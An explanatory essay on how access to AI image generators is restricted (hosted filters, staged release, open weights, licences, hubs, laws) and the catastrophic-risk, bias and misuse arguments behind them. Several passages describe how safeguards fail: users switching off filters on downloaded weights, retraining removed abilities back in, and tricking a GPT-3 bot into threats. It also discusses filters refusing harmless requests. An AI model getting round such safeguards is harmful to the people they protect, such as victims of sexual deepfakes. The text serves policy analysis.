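# Restricting access to AI image generators: the controls and the reasons given for them

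## How access to image generators can be limited, and the three concerns behind the limits

An AI image generator is a model that makes or edits pictures from a written description, other pictures, or both. Researchers built the first ones in the mid-2010s, and the pictures were small and blurry. The technology reached the general public between April and August 2022, when OpenAI released DALL·E 2, Midjourney opened its generator of the same name, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. Use has grown a great deal since then, and OpenAI reports in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people make 4 billion images a week with its tools alone.

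Developers, the sites that distribute models, and governments all limit what the public can do with image generators. An access control is any measure that limits who can use a model, on what terms, or for which outputs, such as an age limit or a filter that blocks nudity. People who defend these controls mostly cite three concerns. They worry that AI could contribute to a catastrophe, that image generators reproduce demographic bias, and that some users harm other people with them, above all by making sexual images of people without their consent. These concerns are quite different and may not call for the same controls.

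### How a generator learns and draws

Image generators are trained on pictures with captions. The makers of early datasets paid people to write the captions. Makers of later datasets crawled the web and used the alternative text that websites attach to their pictures (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, *Situating the social issues of image generation models*, 2023). LAION-5B, the open dataset behind the first Stable Diffusion models, has about 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and captions, too many for anyone to look through.

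The classic way to learn from the pairs is diffusion, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a plain account of it. The training program takes a picture $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to get a spoiled picture $x_t$. It gives the network the spoiled picture, the step number $t$ (which tells the network how much noise to expect) and an encoding $c$ of the caption. The network guesses the noise, and the program adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to shrink the squared error of the guess:

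$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

A network that can identify the noise in a picture can also start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, using the user's prompt in place of the caption, until a picture remains. The same prompt with fresh noise gives a different picture. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes a common way to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the system makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. Many newer systems use flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion that takes fewer steps to turn noise into a picture.

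Diffusion was slow at first and needed a lot of computing power. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, reduced the computation by running the process on a compressed version of the picture, and Stable Diffusion can run on a user's own computer. *LACON* (2026) sets diffusion beside the other main family, autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes building image generation into the chat model GPT-4o, so that the generator could use the chat model's knowledge and rework pictures that users uploaded. Such a system can put knowledge into a picture, for instance as a correctly labelled diagram, which is why concerns about dangerous knowledge extend to image generators.

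What an image generator draws depends heavily on the pictures it was trained on. If most of the nurses in those pictures were women, the word "nurse" will tend to produce a woman. If the pictures included pornography, the model has learned to draw naked bodies.

### Hosted access and open weights

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. The developer can keep this file on its own servers and let people send requests over the internet, which is called hosted access. Or it can publish the file so that anyone can run and alter the model on their own machine, which is called open weights.

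A host sees every request. It can surround the model with filters (classifiers that block a request, an uploaded picture or a finished image), keep logs, ask customers who they are, and close accounts. If the model has a dangerous fault, the host can patch it or take it offline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why none of these controls carry over to a downloaded copy. The filters are separate programs, so a user who has the files can switch them off. No host sees the requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also train the model further on pictures they choose. This produces a fine-tuned variant, which is an altered copy or a small add-on file that is especially good at some subject or style, or at one person's face.

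Openness has real benefits, which Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Outside researchers can study an open model without asking its maker, and a few firms do not control the technology. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, treats the tension between spreading control more widely and limiting harm as central to every release decision. Hosting a model makes control possible but does not ensure it, and a host that sets its filters loosely loses most of the advantage.

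### One request, start to finish

Suppose an office worker uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a birthday card showing the colleague as an astronaut. The request is harmless and should go through. It still passes every point at which someone could have stopped a harmful request.

Some of those points come well before the request. In training-data filtering, the developer removes a kind of image from the training data, usually with an automatic classifier that scores each picture, so that the model never learns to make that kind well. After training, the developer can withhold the weights, either permanently or until it has watched people use a hosted version for a while. Widening access in steps, with checks in between, is called staged release. Withholding can fail, as it did when Stability AI opened a hosted version of Stable Diffusion first and, Solaiman notes, the weights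 leaked 12 days later.

The host can also control who uses the generator and how much. It can admit people gradually from a waiting list, or reject those who plan to use it in risky ways; OpenAI asked early users of DALL·E 2 to state their intentions. It can check identity or age. It can charge money, which links the account to a bank card and makes a thousand attempts expensive, and it can cap the number of images per user.

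OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how one current host handles image requests. A language model checks the prompt and can refuse it before the generator runs. A monitoring model checks the uploaded photograph, both alone and together with the prompt, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can combine to produce a forbidden edit. The monitor also checks the finished image before the user sees it. Later reviews look for patterns of misuse, and the company can suspend an account. OpenAI also adds metadata and a hidden watermark to show that an AI made the image. These marks don't prevent anyone from making an image, but they may help the people who receive one.

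Filters work from words and pixels, which don't show whether someone has consented, and better engineering can't fully remove this limit. Solaiman makes this point about sexual content, and adds that somebody has to decide what counts as unacceptable, so a filter on sensitive subjects can block whole groups of people.

If the office worker had used a downloaded model, the request would have bypassed the access checks and, if the worker chose, the filters too. Other parties could still impose some limits. The developer's licence can forbid certain uses. Model hubs, sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai that host models and variants for download, can refuse or delete a variant. Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores, which matters for nudifiers, the apps and sites that turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image. A legislature can ban the tool, or ban making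 or sharing an image. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) trace this supply chain for open video generators from the developer through a hub to people who modify the model, and then to apps that require no skill. They consider the developers and hubs the bottlenecks.

| Control | Who applies it | After the release of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Developer | Survives in part; further training can put the missing ability back |
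| Withheld weights | Developer | Gone, and the developer cannot undo the release |
| Waiting list | Developer or host | Weak; one approved user can pass the file on |
| Identity or age check | Host | Gone for anyone who runs a copy |
| Payment and caps on use | Host | Gone for anyone who runs a copy |
| Prompt, upload and output filters | Host | The user can switch them off |
| Account ban | Host | Gone for anyone who runs a copy |
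| Licence terms | Developer | Still in force on paper, very hard to enforce |
| Model hub rules | Hub | Survive, though a variant can move to another hub |
| App store removal | Apple, Google | Survives for apps; does not reach websites or home use |
| Legal ban | Legislature, police, regulators | Survives, as far as anyone enforces it |

Filtering the training data leaves a gap in what the model learns, and because that gap is part of the weights, users can't simply switch the filtering off. Kamachee and colleagues value it because someone who wants to abuse the model must first train the missing ability into it. But once one person has done that and a model hub hosts the resulting variant, everyone else can download it, so the value of filtering depends partly on what the hubs allow. Developers can also try to remove an ability after training or make the model resist retraining. Casper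 and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard of this sort, and that the realistic aim is to make the work tedious.

### The three concerns

Catastrophic risk means harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties. An image generator might contribute directly, by producing an image that helps someone make a weapon they could not have made alone. It might also contribute indirectly. If developers get used to publishing the weights of image models, they may eventually do the same with another kind of model that is truly dangerous, and published weights cannot be taken back. Solaiman argues more generally that careful release of weaker systems sets a precedent for stronger ones. AI-safety researchers and large developers whose internal rules address severe harms raise this concern most. OpenAI's rules, for example, cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks,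 and AI that improves itself.

Bias can do harm without anyone intending it. For example, someone who types "a nurse" twenty times might get twenty women. The problem is the pattern across the pictures rather than any single one, and millions of ordinary users then spread that pattern through slides, adverts and schoolbooks. The concern also covers generators that draw some groups badly or rarely. It comes chiefly from AI ethics, which studies how these systems affect people in everyday use. Katirai and colleagues, who take this approach, treat bias as one of seven clusters of social issues, alongside others such as privacy and intellectual property.

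One concern is misuse, in which someone uses a generator to harm another person. For example, a pupil might copy a classmate's photo from social media and put it through a nudifier. The result is a non-consensual intimate image, meaning a sexual or nude image of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. If the classmate is a child, it is also child sexual abuse material, a term that includes images made by AI. Political fakes and fraud are also misuse, but sexual images have prompted most of the effort to restrict generators. Child-protection organisations, victims' advocates and legislators press this concern hardest.

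Some people and organizations hold more than one of these concerns. Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote both the general paper on open-weight risks and the paper on sexual deepfakes. The general paper also has co-authors from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit best known for its warnings about extinction, and from Hugging Face, a model hub. Solaiman considers bias and malicious use in the same list. OpenAI discusses sexual deepfakes and biological weapons a few paragraphs apart in one document. A restriction therefore often has several stated reasons, and it takes some care to work out which of them actually motivates it.

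### Which evidence bears on which concern

Because the feared catastrophes have not happened, the case for catastrophic risk rests on argument and on expert tests for novice uplift, which is help that lets an untrained person do a dangerous task they could not otherwise do. A good test can establish whether a particular model has a dangerous ability, but not how many people would ever use it. Such tests also provide no evidence about release habits, where the case rests almost entirely on argument and historical comparison.

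An audit is the natural way to measure bias. A researcher submits the same prompt many times, sorts the people in the pictures by apparent gender or skin tone, and compares the shares with a benchmark. The result depends heavily on which benchmark is used. If nine in ten nurses in a country are women, a set of pictures showing only female nurses overrepresents women by 10 percentage points compared with the workforce, but by 50 points compared with equal shares. An audit can establish what a generator produces, but a different kind of study is needed to find out whether the pictures change how anyone thinks or acts.

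Researchers can estimate misuse by counting reports to hotlines and model variants on sharing hubs, or by surveying people about what they have done or suffered. These figures include only what someone noticed, reported or admitted, and better detection can raise them even when abuse has not increased. The categories are also imprecise. Kamachee and colleagues point out that AI-related reports to the main American hotline for child exploitation cover grooming guides as well as images. In their own count of sexual models, they assume that sexual use in general is a fair proxy for non-consensual use.

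None of these methods directly shows whether a control works. Comparisons before and after a change in access come closest, but other things change in the same months, and users may just move elsewhere. A case report on a single episode can show how one failure led to the next, but not how common such episodes are. Developers' own documents are good evidence of the reasons a company gives and the controls it describes, but weaker evidence of results, since the company picks the tests. OpenAI cautions that the hostile prompts in its safety tests do not reflect how often such prompts arise in real use. The text of a law establishes what is illegal, but someone has to search for the illegal tools to learn whether they are gone.

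## What each concern must show to justify a restriction

The fact that people can do harm with an image generator is not enough to justify restricting it. They may have been able to do the same harm with older tools, they may switch to another generator when the first one refuses, and the restriction may place a heavy burden on ordinary users. Most disputes about access are about one of these points.

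### Harm beyond what older tools allow

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that anyone who warns about open weights should show marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. The release can also be compared with a hosted version of the same model, but they caution against assuming that the hosted version is safe, since its safeguards fail too.

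Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst first describes the threat (who would do the harm, how, and with what resources), then the risk that exists without open models, then the defences already in place. Only then, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, on subjects from phishing to child sexual abuse material, and found the analysis incomplete in six. An incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't establish that open models add to the risk.

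Comparison with older tools can change whether a restriction is justified. An open language model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but so does the web, and Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over an internet connection. The models in those studies are now more than two years old, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

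They worked through two cases in full. For software that finds security holes automatically, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had such tools before and defenders can use the new ones too. For sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable. Photoshop had long allowed such fakes, and by 2020 people had used a bot on the messaging app Telegram to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open generators brought shared variants that depict one particular person and that people with no skill can use, and by 2024 there were already real victims.

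Even so, the analysis gives little support for withholding the base models. Many of them run on a laptop or a phone, so Kapoor and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to stop their spread. They favour action against variants tailored to making sexual images of real people, and against distribution of the images. The NTIA, a US government agency that reported on open weights, likewise says that part of the risk depends on how well platforms prevent harmful content from spreading. A regulator who finds a high marginal risk therefore still has to decide where in the supply chain to act.

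### A simple test

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it has no way of trading the added risk against the benefits. A simple inequality brings in the other side. A restriction pays if

$$N \times d \times h > c$$

where $N$ is the number of harmful attempts, $d$ is the share of them that the restriction truly prevents, $h$ is the harm of each, and $c$ is the cost to legitimate users.

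People often overestimate $d$ because they count every blocked attempt as a prevented image. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make 10,000 attempts to produce a sexual image of someone they know, and a filter blocks 90% of them, or 9,000. If 70% of the people who were blocked then succeed with another tool, the filter has prevented 2,700 images, and $d$ is 0.27 rather than 0.9. The table shows how $d$ changes with these invented percentages.

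| Blocked by the filter | Blocked, but succeed elsewhere | Images prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 2,700 |
| 99% | 70% | 2,970 |
| 90% | 50% | 4,500 |
| 90% | 100% | 0 |

A nearly perfect filter prevents only 270 more images, while making the alternatives harder to find prevents 1,800 more. On these numbers, a developer who wants to reduce the total harm should worry less about the last few prompts that get past its filter than about where the rejected users go next. Marginal risk also matters here, because if older tools do the job just as easily, nearly everyone who is blocked will succeed elsewhere, and $d$ falls towards zero.

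It is harder to account for the harmless requests a filter refuses. Suppose the same filter refuses 500,000 of them. It is then justified only if preventing one sexual image is worth more than about 185 needless refusals. Many people would readily accept that trade, since a refusal usually causes a minute of annoyance and a fake nude can hurt a teenager for the rest of their time at school. But some refusals do more harm than that, and there is no natural unit for comparing them with a victim's distress. The test also treats all attempts as equally harmful, although the people who go elsewhere are probably more determined and may do worse things with the pictures.

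### Why the three concerns come apart

With a catastrophe, $N$ is very small and $h$ is very large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five groups try to build a weapon with an AI model's help, and that each would succeed if nothing stopped it. If a restriction has a 27% chance of stopping each group, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all five is about one in 700. If it has a 90% chance of stopping each group, the chance that it stops all five is 59%, and at 99% it is 95%. A restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe therefore needs a $d$ very close to one. In reality the attempts aren't independent, since all five groups could use one leaked copy of the weights.

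A leaky restriction can still pass the test when the harm is vast, because even a small fraction of a vast harm is large. The test therefore needs care, since anyone free to set $h$ as high as they like can justify almost any restriction, including a ban on a model that would never have helped anybody build anything. The case for catastrophic risk has to show that the model makes a real contribution, and expert tests of novice uplift are supposed to supply that evidence.

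The indirect version of the concern is that open image models set a bad precedent. On this view, most of the benefit of restricting an image generator would come later, with some other model, so defenders have to show that restraint now makes restraint more likely then. Restricting image generators could instead make later restraint less likely, if people who resent restrictions on harmless pictures come to distrust every restriction that follows.

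Sexual misuse has a much larger $N$, and each case does serious but limited harm, so a restriction that prevents only some cases is still worth having. A filter that prevents 2,700 out of 10,000 images doesn't solve the problem, but it spares up to 2,700 people. Justifying a restriction on these grounds requires evidence that a good share of offenders give up when the easy method is no longer available.

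Bias differs from misuse because it can cause harm without anyone attempting it. If a developer cuts its users from a million to 100,000, the numbers of stereotyped and useful pictures both fall by about nine tenths, and the remaining pictures are as biased as before. The developer can reduce the bias by changing the model, its training data or the way the system interprets prompts. Limiting the number of users can help indirectly if the developer uses the time to find and fix the problem before opening the system to everyone.

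In some ways bias is a reason for more access. Kapoor and colleagues note that members of harmed groups have often found faults that developers missed, and that researchers need the training data to trace how a model picks up and amplifies a bias. Solaiman expects systems to perform more unevenly across groups when fewer perspectives go into building them. Bias therefore counts against keeping outsiders away from a model, unless the developer gives auditors access another way.

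### The problem of imitators

A host can have excellent filters and still fail to limit what the public can do. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued this in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI had guarded DALL·E 2 carefully, and the three knew of no clearly successful attempt to get particularly offensive pictures out of it. Yet less than five months after OpenAI presented the model, Stability AI had released a comparable one, Stable Diffusion, to the public. They concluded that a safeguard has not worked if someone else can copy the system and leave the safeguard out. In the test, $d$ therefore has to count everything people can do after a release, including with imitations.

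They hold OpenAI partly responsible. By showing that such a model was possible, the company made it easier for others to raise money to build one, and it also published many details of its approach. Its long report on the risks barely mentioned imitation, although others had already imitated its language model GPT-3. They also argue that the pattern matters beyond image generators. If a careful company can lose control of a technology this quickly, they see little hope for the strategy of building very powerful AI first in order to build it safely, because it would probably lead less careful developers to build the same dangerous technology sooner.

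It is unclear how much OpenAI's release contributed. Stability AI confirmed that DALL·E 2 was a principal inspiration, but the research paper behind Stable Diffusion came out in 2021, before DALL·E 2. OpenAI may have hastened the open model by stirring up interest and investment, but it did not supply the central technique. If imitators can draw on a whole research field, one company's secrecy delays them less than the essay suggests. Casper and his co-authors themselves think that generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, and they value delay because it gives regulators and safety researchers time to catch up.

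They propose three principles for developers:

- Narrow function. A developer should build a system for a limited purpose, for instance by training it on a narrower set of pictures, and should make it hard to widen that purpose later.
- Limited access. This covers filters and restrictions on who may use the system, and also secrecy about how to train it, because a technology is only as restricted as its least restricted version.
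- A full cost-benefit analysis. The developer should set out the possible harms and benefits and argue that the benefits are greater. They think DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion fail here, since they see no fundamental social benefit in general image generators apart from entertainment.

The third principle drew the most criticism in the comments. One reader said that someone in the 1910s could have made the same argument against film, which was entertaining and useful for propaganda. The authors replied that film had obvious uses in education and communication even then, and that they doubted image generators would ever entertain people on the same scale. Another reader said that nobody restricts cameras because some people use them for voyeurism. The same reader thought image generators could be very useful for teaching, such as by replacing slides full of text. The authors liked the idea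 but answered that a narrower model, trained on scientific graphics, would probably do that with much less risk.

The readers made the stronger argument in this exchange. Image generators are now very widely used, and current ones can draw labelled diagrams. Such heavy use makes $c$ hard to dismiss, though it doesn't prove a large benefit. But the camera comparison is weaker than it looks, because a voyeur with a camera has to get near the victim, while someone with a generator needs only a few photographs from the internet.

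The reader who raised film also complained that the essay never counted the victims, and said that a hundred a year would be sad but small next to human extinction. The reply cited a 2019 study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online, before the new generators existed, and predicted many more. It also rejected the comparison with extinction, because slowing the race to copy and publish models would reduce both dangers. That is a fair answer to the charge of misplaced priorities, but it doesn't supply the missing $N$, because the study counted videos rather than victims and was too early to show what Stable Diffusion added. Another commenter, who had played with Stable Diffusion for a week, found Photoshop easier for realistic fakes. The reply was that the danger lay in newer add-on tools that teach a model a person's face from a handful of pictures. Kapoor and colleagues came to much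 the same view in 2024.

Another objection was that governments should regulate how tools are used instead of the tools themselves. One commenter argued that society lets scientists develop gene editing and regulates what they do with it, and that legislators could simply make sexual deepfakes a crime. One of the authors did not object to this in principle, but said that nobody yet had good technical means of enforcing such rules and that developers should hold back the most powerful successors until those means existed. The authors also denied wanting government bans and preferred to rely on existing powers, such as those of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency.

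### The charge of "safety theater"

Another member of the same forum argued in 2022 that blocking outputs is mostly "safety theater". On this view, a company that releases a model and publishes enough detail for others to reproduce it has in effect released everything the model can do, even if it filters the outputs. When an open copy appears a few months later, someone else takes the blame, so the filters protect the company from lawsuits and embarrassment more than they protect the public. A company that really thought an ability was dangerous would not release the model at all.

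The post gives three reasons why this does damage. First, censors have a poor record. Almost everyone now regards Hollywood's mid-twentieth-century moral code as a mistake, and at least one Chinese image generator refuses prompts with the word "democracy". Second, a filter hides faults without removing them, so a model can look safer than it is and its worst behaviour can go unstudied. Third, when companies describe nudity filters and bans on famous faces as AI safety, people start to think that AI safety means prudishness and stop listening to warnings about extinction. The post proposes leaving unwanted material out of the training data, admitting when liability is the reason for a block, and using separate words for separate kinds of safety work. It makes an exception for clearly illegal or unethical material, such as child sexual abuse images.

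One commenter asked what was wrong with stopping a model from producing slurs or threats. People had already tricked a GPT-3 bot into making violent threats, which seemed good evidence that some filtering was necessary. The post's author replied that filters measure crude stand-ins for harm. On TikTok, for example, users dodge the filters with code words, while videos about war or sex education become harder to find. The commenter thought this was a much bigger problem for people's speech than for a model's output, and the author largely agreed. The post also offered a handful of tweets as evidence that filters had affected the reputation of AI safety, but the commenter doubted that filters had much to do with it, because the field's quarrel with AI ethics was older and wider.

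The post and the essay by Casper and colleagues both observe that a filter on one company's website doesn't make an ability unavailable elsewhere. One side concludes that developers should restrict more, and earlier, while the other concludes that they should make less show of restricting. The charge that restrictions are for show has some force for catastrophic risk, where a control that people can get around is of little use. It has much less force for sexual images, because a filter that stops a teenager from making a fake nude of a classmate helps the classmate even if the company only wanted to avoid legal trouble.

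### A call for export controls, and the replies

In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Her letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, urged them to use any powers they had, including export controls, to act against the "unsafe release" of Stable Diffusion and similar models. She described pictures of violently beaten Asian women and pornography of real people, and said users had probably made sexual images of children. She admitted that nobody could know the extent, because people ran the model on their own machines. Eshoo was also promoting a national research cloud that would give more people the means to work on AI, and did not oppose broad access as such.

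She compared AI models with nuclear materials, which can generate electricity or kill on a huge scale. She was applying a remedy designed for catastrophe to misuse. Export controls suit goods that few people have and that officials can track. Stable Diffusion was already on a great many computers, so $d$ would have been close to zero for that model, and the controls could have made a difference only to its successors. In her next letter, in October 2022, she instead used an example of misuse to support a warning about catastrophe. DataGuidance reported that she warned of the danger AI posed to biosecurity and cited Stable Diffusion as an example of what happens when developers release models without safeguards. The example shows that a company can be careless, but it is not evidence that an image model helps anyone with biology.

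Ryan Khurana, who worked for a company that makes generative AI, answered her in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that the United States became a leader in technology by punishing people who break the law with a tool, not by restricting the tool in advance. He compared image generators to the internet, which carries vile material but which few people want gatekeepers for. He also pointed out that new products built on Stability AI's model had appeared in under two months, and that the same technology can help detect illegal pictures.

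Punishment after the fact depends on someone finding the offender and caring enough to prosecute. Casper and colleagues report that police told victims of sexual deepfakes to "go offline". Khurana also makes an exception for tools built to enable harm. Nudifiers are clearly such tools, so even Khurana's defence of open models leaves room for banning them.

The philosopher James Brusseau, in *Acceleration AI Ethics* (2022), goes further. He uses Stability AI as the model for an ethics that speeds innovation up. It has five elements:

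- Uncertainty about what people will do with a generator is a reason to release it.
- Innovation has value in itself, as art does, before anyone counts its effects.
- The answer to problems with AI is more AI. Brusseau's example is a $200,000 prize that Stability AI offered for the best open-source deepfake detector.
- Rules should emerge from what users do instead of coming from a committee beforehand.
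- Ethicists should work alongside engineers during development and not police them from outside.

In practice, this moves the burden of proof. As Brusseau sees it, OpenAI released its model only as far as it could justify, whereas Stability AI released first and left others to give reasons for stopping. In the test's terms, critics must then show that $N \times d \times h$ exceeds $c$, and if nobody knows whether it does, the release goes ahead. Putting the burden on critics is more reasonable for reversible harms. If critics find their evidence a year after an open release, the model will already have spread widely. Brusseau concedes that whether prizes for detectors work is an empirical question.

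Brusseau would let users correct bias in the pictures themselves. Stability AI's founder had complained that some companies assign a random gender to words that don't specify one, so that a request for a sumo wrestler may produce a woman. Under Brusseau's proposal, users would type "male sumo" or "female sumo", and the model would be trained on their choices until it learned what each person wants. He admits that this may go wrong, and mentions a model that drew black swans when asked for a swan. A deeper problem is that the people making the pictures may not be the people shown in them. A group that rarely uses the generator has little say in how it appears, and the victim of a fake nude has no say in how the picture is made.

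### Who gets to decide

Restrictions on access also give power to whoever runs them. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model alone decides what is acceptable, much as social media companies do, while anyone can adapt an open model to other standards. Even an open model's safety filter can reflect one company's values. Solaiman notes that Stable Diffusion's filter blocked sexual images but mostly let violence and gore through. Casper and colleagues criticize open release, but they also don't want a few technology executives in charge of powerful AI.

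One way to soften the conflict is to stop treating release as a choice between open and closed. Solaiman describes a gradient with six levels:

1. Fully closed: only the developer can use or study the system.
2. Staged: the developer widens access over time.
3. Hosted: the public uses the system through a simple interface.
4. Access through a programming interface, or API: outside software can send requests, which allows more research while the developer still tracks use.
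5. Downloadable: people can get the weights, though the developer may withhold other parts, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: everything is available, including the data.

The levels are useful because the three concerns favor different levels of access. Someone who fears a catastrophe will want to stay near the closed end of the gradient until tests are finished. An auditor of bias wants more than a hosted interface, and ideally the training data. For misuse, the big step is from the fourth level to the fifth, where the host can no longer see the requests. The gradient sets out these options but doesn't determine who should choose among them.

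In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) defends the middle of this scale. Structured access lets people use a model without getting a copy of it, which requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction keep users from removing the use controls. A developer can't achieve this by publishing a model with a piece missing. Microsoft researchers tried that with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive, by releasing it without the final code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't run it at all or found substitute code online and could use it without restriction.

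Shevlane takes the complaint about power seriously, but replies that developers needn't make the decisions. Governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as governments do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also questions whether open release spreads power, since it lets each person use a model but gives them no say over how others use it. "Democratising" AI can mean either wide use or collective control, and open release can undermine collective control. This applies well to sexual deepfakes, because once the weights are public, a community that wants to forbid fake nudes has lost one way to enforce the rule.

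The weakness of structured access is that it leaves the company in charge until the outside bodies exist. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes giving the job to regulators, who would run separate tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work. But moving the decision from a company to a government makes it more accountable only if the government explains itself. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the tool that Eshoo had suggested, on two of Anthropic's hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans then had to write to the department to ask what legal authority it had used and what criteria it had applied.

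### Whether safety and ethics support the same controls

If AI safety and AI ethics researchers agreed on controls, it would matter less that their reasons differ. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) argues that closer integration is necessary and feasible because both fields want AI systems to respect human values, and it proposes shared research programmes and venues. So far the two fields mostly work separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score nearly all of them on how far they engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 59 tried to connect the two fields and 32 were openly confrontational.

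The 95.4% figure is less bad than it sounds, because a technical paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score for engagement, and most papers on any subject have no reason to discuss a neighbouring field. The papers' topics are more informative. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that ethics papers focus more on injustice and harms that people already suffer, while safety papers focus more on anticipating risks from future abilities. Researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

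Both fields have reason to want developers of image generators to document their training data and let outsiders test their models. This shared interest in transparency does not justify keeping weights private, however, and may be an argument against it. Shevlane suggests a possible compromise in which approved researchers could examine the inside of a hosted model but not copy it. That would help both those who audit models for bias and those who test them for dangerous abilities, but it would not settle the dispute over whether the general public should be able to download the model.

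### Whether restriction is futile

The most common practical objection is that restrictions come too late. Capable open models already exist, so anyone one company turns away can use another company's model. If this is true, everyone who is blocked succeeds elsewhere, $d$ is zero, and a restriction with any drawback is unjustified.

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply to it in their study of video generators. They argue from harm reduction, the idea that a measure can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone, and their main comparison is with digital piracy. Anyone who tries hard enough can find a pirated film, yet one study they cite found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Many people give up when the easiest method is no longer available. Kamachee and colleagues expect this effect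 to be especially useful against sexual deepfakes because many of the offenders are minors with little technical skill.

They also think early choices have lasting effects. The LAION-5B dataset came out in March 2022. Researchers reported in December 2023 that it contained child sexual abuse material, and a cleaned version followed only in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use some of them. A careless release also attracts a community that builds tools and habits around it. If every developer reasons that the damage is already done, each new model adds to it, and the objection becomes an excuse for all of them to lower their standards.

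Piracy is an imperfect comparison. A blocked pirate can buy the film, whereas someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute and might search harder or give up. A rise in legal sales also doesn't measure how many people stopped pirating. Still, the reply holds even if the effect is modest. In the invented example, the filter would prevent 900 images even if 90% of blocked users succeeded elsewhere. A critic who calls the filter useless would have to show that practically nobody gives up. Kamachee and colleagues don't conclude that open weights do more harm than good overall. They value the research that open models allow, expect such models to keep coming, and want developers and model hubs to make abuse harder without prohibiting the models.

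The reply that friction deters casual offenders doesn't apply to catastrophic risk, because someone who has set out to kill thousands of people is not a casual offender. If an open model did give such a person the help they lacked, safeguards on other models would make little difference.

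## Reasons and controls in developers' release documents

Developers usually release an image generator with an announcement or a system card, which is a report on the model's risks and safeguards. These documents give the company's own reasons for its restrictions. In 2022 OpenAI, Google and Stability AI all had powerful new image generators that could be used to do much the same harm. OpenAI gave users access gradually, Google gave no users access, and Stability AI released its model's weights for free.

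### DALL·E 2 opens gradually

OpenAI previewed DALL·E 2 in April 2022 to at most 400 people. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*, these included 200 OpenAI employees and 165 "company friends", such as board members, a few people from Microsoft, and friends and relatives of staff. The rest were ten creative professionals and a few researchers. OpenAI kept the group small so that people could review the pictures and study how the model might be misused. It admitted that choosing users this way wasn't inclusive and could favour some groups, but thought it right for a first step.

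The preview also had technical controls. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, blocked prompts and uploads that seemed to break its rules, and used techniques to prevent realistic pictures of real people's faces. The rules forbade violent, adult and political images. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, count ten measures in all, including keeping the weights secret, having an outside team look for faults, and banning people who typed too many suspicious prompts.

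In May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. Users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed that about 30% of the flagged images broke the rules, which is at most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or publicly shared images. This figure is a weak guide to how the public would behave, because OpenAI had picked most of these users, and it leaves out violations that the detection system missed.

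OpenAI's reasons for limiting faces changed over the next two months. In May, Jang gave bias as the reason for asking users not to share realistic pictures that included faces. In July, OpenAI said in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that, to reduce the risk of deceptive images, it rejected uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. It now treated bias separately, as a fault to correct in the system, by changing how the system handled prompts such as "CEO" that don't mention race or gender.

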